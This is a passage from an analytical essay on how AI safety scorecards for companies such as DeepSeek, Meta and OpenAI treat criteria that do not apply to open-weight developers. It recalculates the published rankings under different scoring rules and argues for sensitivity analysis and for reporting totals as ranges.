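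A substitute criterion would also have changed the order at the bottom of the table quite easily. With the full 0.24, DeepSeek would have needed only 0.06 on the substitutes to pass xAI and Microsoft. Meta would have needed much more to pass the companies above it: 0.53 for OpenAI, 0.68 for Google DeepMind and 0.95 for Anthropic. The invented "typical" developer in the section on substitutes scored 0.05, which would have left DeepSeek just behind Microsoft. Differences this small are within the rounding error, so a rater shouldn't describe DeepSeek as last or fifth based on them.

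Dropping the not-applicable categories, misuse prevention and security, left the ranking unchanged only because no open-weight developer was near the top. A company that matched Anthropic in the five other categories but published its weights and ran no service would score 25.7% under the zero rule and 33.8% if the rater dropped those two categories. Anthropic scored 27.5%. The company's lead in the second case would come entirely from being excused from two hard categories, where Anthropic scored 12% for misuse prevention and 3% for security.

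### The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute weigh indicators as they see fit, so an outsider has to assume the weights. The calculations below give the nine indicators under Current Harms equal weight.

DeepSeek has an overall score of 0.47 and a D- for Current Harms. The institute appears to round down when it assigns letter grades (OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, although a C+ is worth 2.3), so a D- could mean any domain score from 0.7 to just under 1.0. If reviewers scored DeepSeek zero on one indicator, such as fine-tuning, dropping that indicator would raise the domain score by an eighth and the overall score by a sixth of that increase, or 0.015 to 0.021. DeepSeek would still rank below xAI, the next company up, which has 0.65. The gap of 0.18 is about nine times the largest possible increase.

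DeepSeek would overtake xAI only if the institute dropped five or six of the nine indicators and DeepSeek had scored zero on all of those dropped. Publishing model weights makes at most two of the nine, fine-tuning and watermarking, harder to meet. The assumption that all indicators count equally matters little, because dropping a single indicator on which DeepSeek scored zero would close the gap only if that indicator made up more than half of the domain's weight.

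Giving full marks for not-applicable criteria comes closer to changing the ranking. Raising one indicator from zero to the maximum of 4.3 adds 4.3 ÷ 54 = 0.08 to the overall score. Doing this for both fine-tuning and watermarking would raise DeepSeek's score to 0.63, just below xAI's.

Excusing open-weight developers from the whole Current Harms domain would lower their scores. DeepSeek's score would drop because Current Harms is one of its two best domains, and its average over the other five would be about 0.4. Z.ai would fall further, from 0.88 to around 0.7.

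One pair of companies is close enough for the treatment of a single indicator to matter. Z.ai, whose flagship model has public weights, scores 0.88, and Alibaba, whose flagship is closed, scores 0.87. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers ignored any of the nine indicators for Z.ai because its weights are public. If they ignored one, scoring it zero instead would lower Z.ai's overall score by 0.03 to 0.04 and put it behind Alibaba. If they scored that indicator zero, ignoring it would increase Z.ai's lead.

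Z.ai and Alibaba are effectively tied, whichever rule the reviewers used. With seven reviewers and six domains, the overall score moves by 0.007 when one reviewer changes one grade by a single step, such as from C- to C, so a gap of 0.01 means very little.

The same rule can affect the ranking more in one edition than in another. Scores were much closer together in the previous edition, from winter 2025, when the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12, Meta 1.10, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba 0.98. Current Harms also had only seven indicators, so each counted for more. Dropping one zero-scored indicator would have raised Z.ai to about 1.15, still behind xAI, and dropping two would have raised it to about 1.2, putting it in fourth place. In the summer 2026 edition, the same exemption would still leave Z.ai below 1.0, far behind Meta's 1.32.

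### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index allows the most precise comparison of the rules, because it has 100 equally weighted indicators and publishes scores for groups of them. DeepSeek scored 32 and Meta scored 31. OpenAI, the next closed developer above them, scored 35.

If DeepSeek had scored zero on every dropped indicator, it would need nine exemptions to pass OpenAI, because 32 ÷ 92 is 34.8% and 32 ÷ 91 is 35.2%. Meta would need twelve. If exempt indicators received full marks instead of being dropped, each exemption would add a whole point, so DeepSeek would need four and Meta five.

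Wan and colleagues use three groups of indicators that depend on what happens after a model's release. Five indicators cover usage data, such as how much people use the model and where. Seven cover impact, including the products built on the model and how many people use them. The last seven cover monitoring after deployment. The table shows points earned, converted from the published percentages.

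| Group | Indicators | DeepSeek | Meta | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Impact | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A rater could excuse DeepSeek and Meta from one or more of these groups. The next table compares their new percentage scores with OpenAI's published 35% and with OpenAI's score on the same reduced set of indicators.

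| Groups dropped | DeepSeek | Meta | OpenAI, all indicators | OpenAI, same indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Usage data | 33.7 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| Usage data and impact | 36.4 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| All three | 39.5 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 34.6 |

Excusing DeepSeek from the usage data group alone changes no ranks. Excusing it from the impact indicators as well moves it past OpenAI's published score, but OpenAI stays ahead when both companies are compared on the same 88 indicators. This is the misleading kind of reversal, because OpenAI earned only two of the twelve points that DeepSeek was excused from.

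With all three groups dropped, DeepSeek also leads OpenAI on the shared indicators, by 39.5% to 34.6%. OpenAI's lead in the published index comes from these groups, mostly from monitoring. The order depends on whether the monitoring indicators apply to DeepSeek, and IBM's full marks on them suggest that they do.

Meta doesn't pass OpenAI in any row, because dropping whole groups also removes points Meta earned. Meta gets ahead only if the rater drops just the indicators it failed. Dropping the eleven it failed in the usage data and impact groups isn't enough, so the rater would also have to excuse Meta from something else, such as publishing statistics on how often it enforces its usage policy.

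An open-weight developer can meet most of the usage indicators. IBM earned ten of the twelve points for usage data and impact. It told the index team that it lacks key information from the businesses that deploy its models, but that answer can still earn credit. Google, Mistral and xAI scored zero out of five on usage data, although all three served their rated models only through an API and could see the traffic. If the two points that IBM missed were the only ones DeepSeek could not earn, excluding them would make DeepSeek's score 32 ÷ 98 = 32.7%.

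Developers whose flagship models anyone can download could earn even the point for preventing theft of the weights. Wan and colleagues' mitigation scores imply that IBM and AI21 Labs both did, and that DeepSeek and Meta did not.

How the index team gathered its evidence could easily account for DeepSeek's three-point deficit. Companies that wrote their own reports, as OpenAI did, averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the team compiled, as it did for DeepSeek, averaged 25. Part of this gap probably exists because more open companies are more willing to take part. But companies can also include information that no outsider could find, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points just by replying to its first set of scores.

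The index shows no general penalty for publishing weights. Stanford CRFM found open-weight developers ahead in every domain. Their mean total was 50, compared with 35 for closed developers, though high scores from IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) raised the open-weight mean considerably. The median was 32 for open-weight developers and 37 for closed ones, so a typical open-weight developer did slightly worse.

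Closed developers did better on some groups of indicators connected with hosting. On average, they earned 28% of the points for usage data and 45% for monitoring, compared with 20% and 40% for open-weight developers. Together these differences are worth about 0.7 points out of 100, which is much too small to explain why DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are in the bottom half.

### Sensitivity analysis

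The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to combining many measures into one score. It recommends two related checks. Uncertainty analysis measures how much scores and ranks vary when the rater makes different reasonable choices. Sensitivity analysis identifies which of those choices cause most of the variation.

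For an AI scorecard, the rater would first list the choices that other careful people might have made differently. These include the rule for inapplicable criteria, the list of criteria that count as inapplicable, the weights, and whether freed weight stays within a domain. The rater would then recalculate the ranking under many combinations of these choices and record where each company finishes. Four choices with three options each give 81 combinations, which a spreadsheet can cover in full. For choices that vary continuously, such as the weights, raters usually draw values at random several thousand times.

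For the seven companies in AI Lab Watch, dropping the two categories leaves the published ranking unchanged, while giving full marks in those categories moves companies by an average of 2 places.

Varying one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when choices are combined. For example, the rule for inapplicable criteria affects the order of Meta and xAI only if the rater also changes the weights. With the published weights, Meta leads xAI under both rules. If the seven categories had equal weight, the two would tie at 4.4% under the zero rule, because xAI's 28% for sharing risk information would count as much as Meta's 28% for boosting safety research. Dropping misuse prevention and security from Meta's score would then put Meta ahead by 6.2% to 4.4%.

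The range of scores assumed for inapplicable criteria has to be realistic, or the analysis will exaggerate the uncertainty. In July 2025, no company that hosted its model scored above 12% for misuse prevention or 5% for security, so a score of 50% for DeepSeek would be unrealistic. If every score from 0 to 100% is treated as equally likely, DeepSeek finishes ahead of Microsoft in about 95% of cases. A sensible upper limit in each area is the best score earned by a company that hosted its model. The two limits average 8.5%, which would add about 2 points to the totals of Meta and DeepSeek.

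### Reporting the result

With that limit, the uncertain part of the July 2025 table would look like this:

| Company | Published total | Range | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5% | 4.6–6.7% | 4th |
| xAI | 3% | 2.9% | 5th to 7th |
| Microsoft | 3% | 2.9% | 5th to 7th |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 1.5–3.6% | 5th to 7th |

The rank ranges for xAI and Microsoft also allow for rounding, which makes it impossible to tell which company was ahead. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI keep the first three places under every rule. Meta stays fourth however the rater treats open weights, but the order of the last three companies changes.

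The rater should apply the same rule to every company in each recalculation. Comparing Meta's total under the full-marks rule with DeepSeek's under the zero rule would produce a wide range of ranks, but it would be unfair to score the two companies under different rules.

Ranges are less convenient than ranks, and journalists may well ignore them. A rater who wants a single headline ranking can publish one if they choose the rule in advance and mark the pairs of companies whose order changes under another reasonable rule. In the institute's summer 2026 index, for example, Z.ai and Alibaba could share fifth place. Other gaps in that index are wide enough to make a ranking informative.

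Some readers would prefer no numbers. When Stein-Perlman announced the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one commenter asked why it showed so many scores if its author didn't feel great about them. Another asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers convey a lot of real information and that more conservative alternatives would not. One of the site's designers added that they help readers find the categories where companies differ most.

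Both sides are partly right, and the recalculations suggest a compromise. The scores for single categories are useful and don't depend on the rule, except where a category doesn't apply. The rule mainly affects the total, so the total most needs to be reported as a range.

If the rater publishes both D and the share of the scorecard it is based on, readers can apply their own rule. For example, a reader who thinks lost controls deserve a score of 0.2 can multiply D by 1 − ω and add 0.2 × ω.
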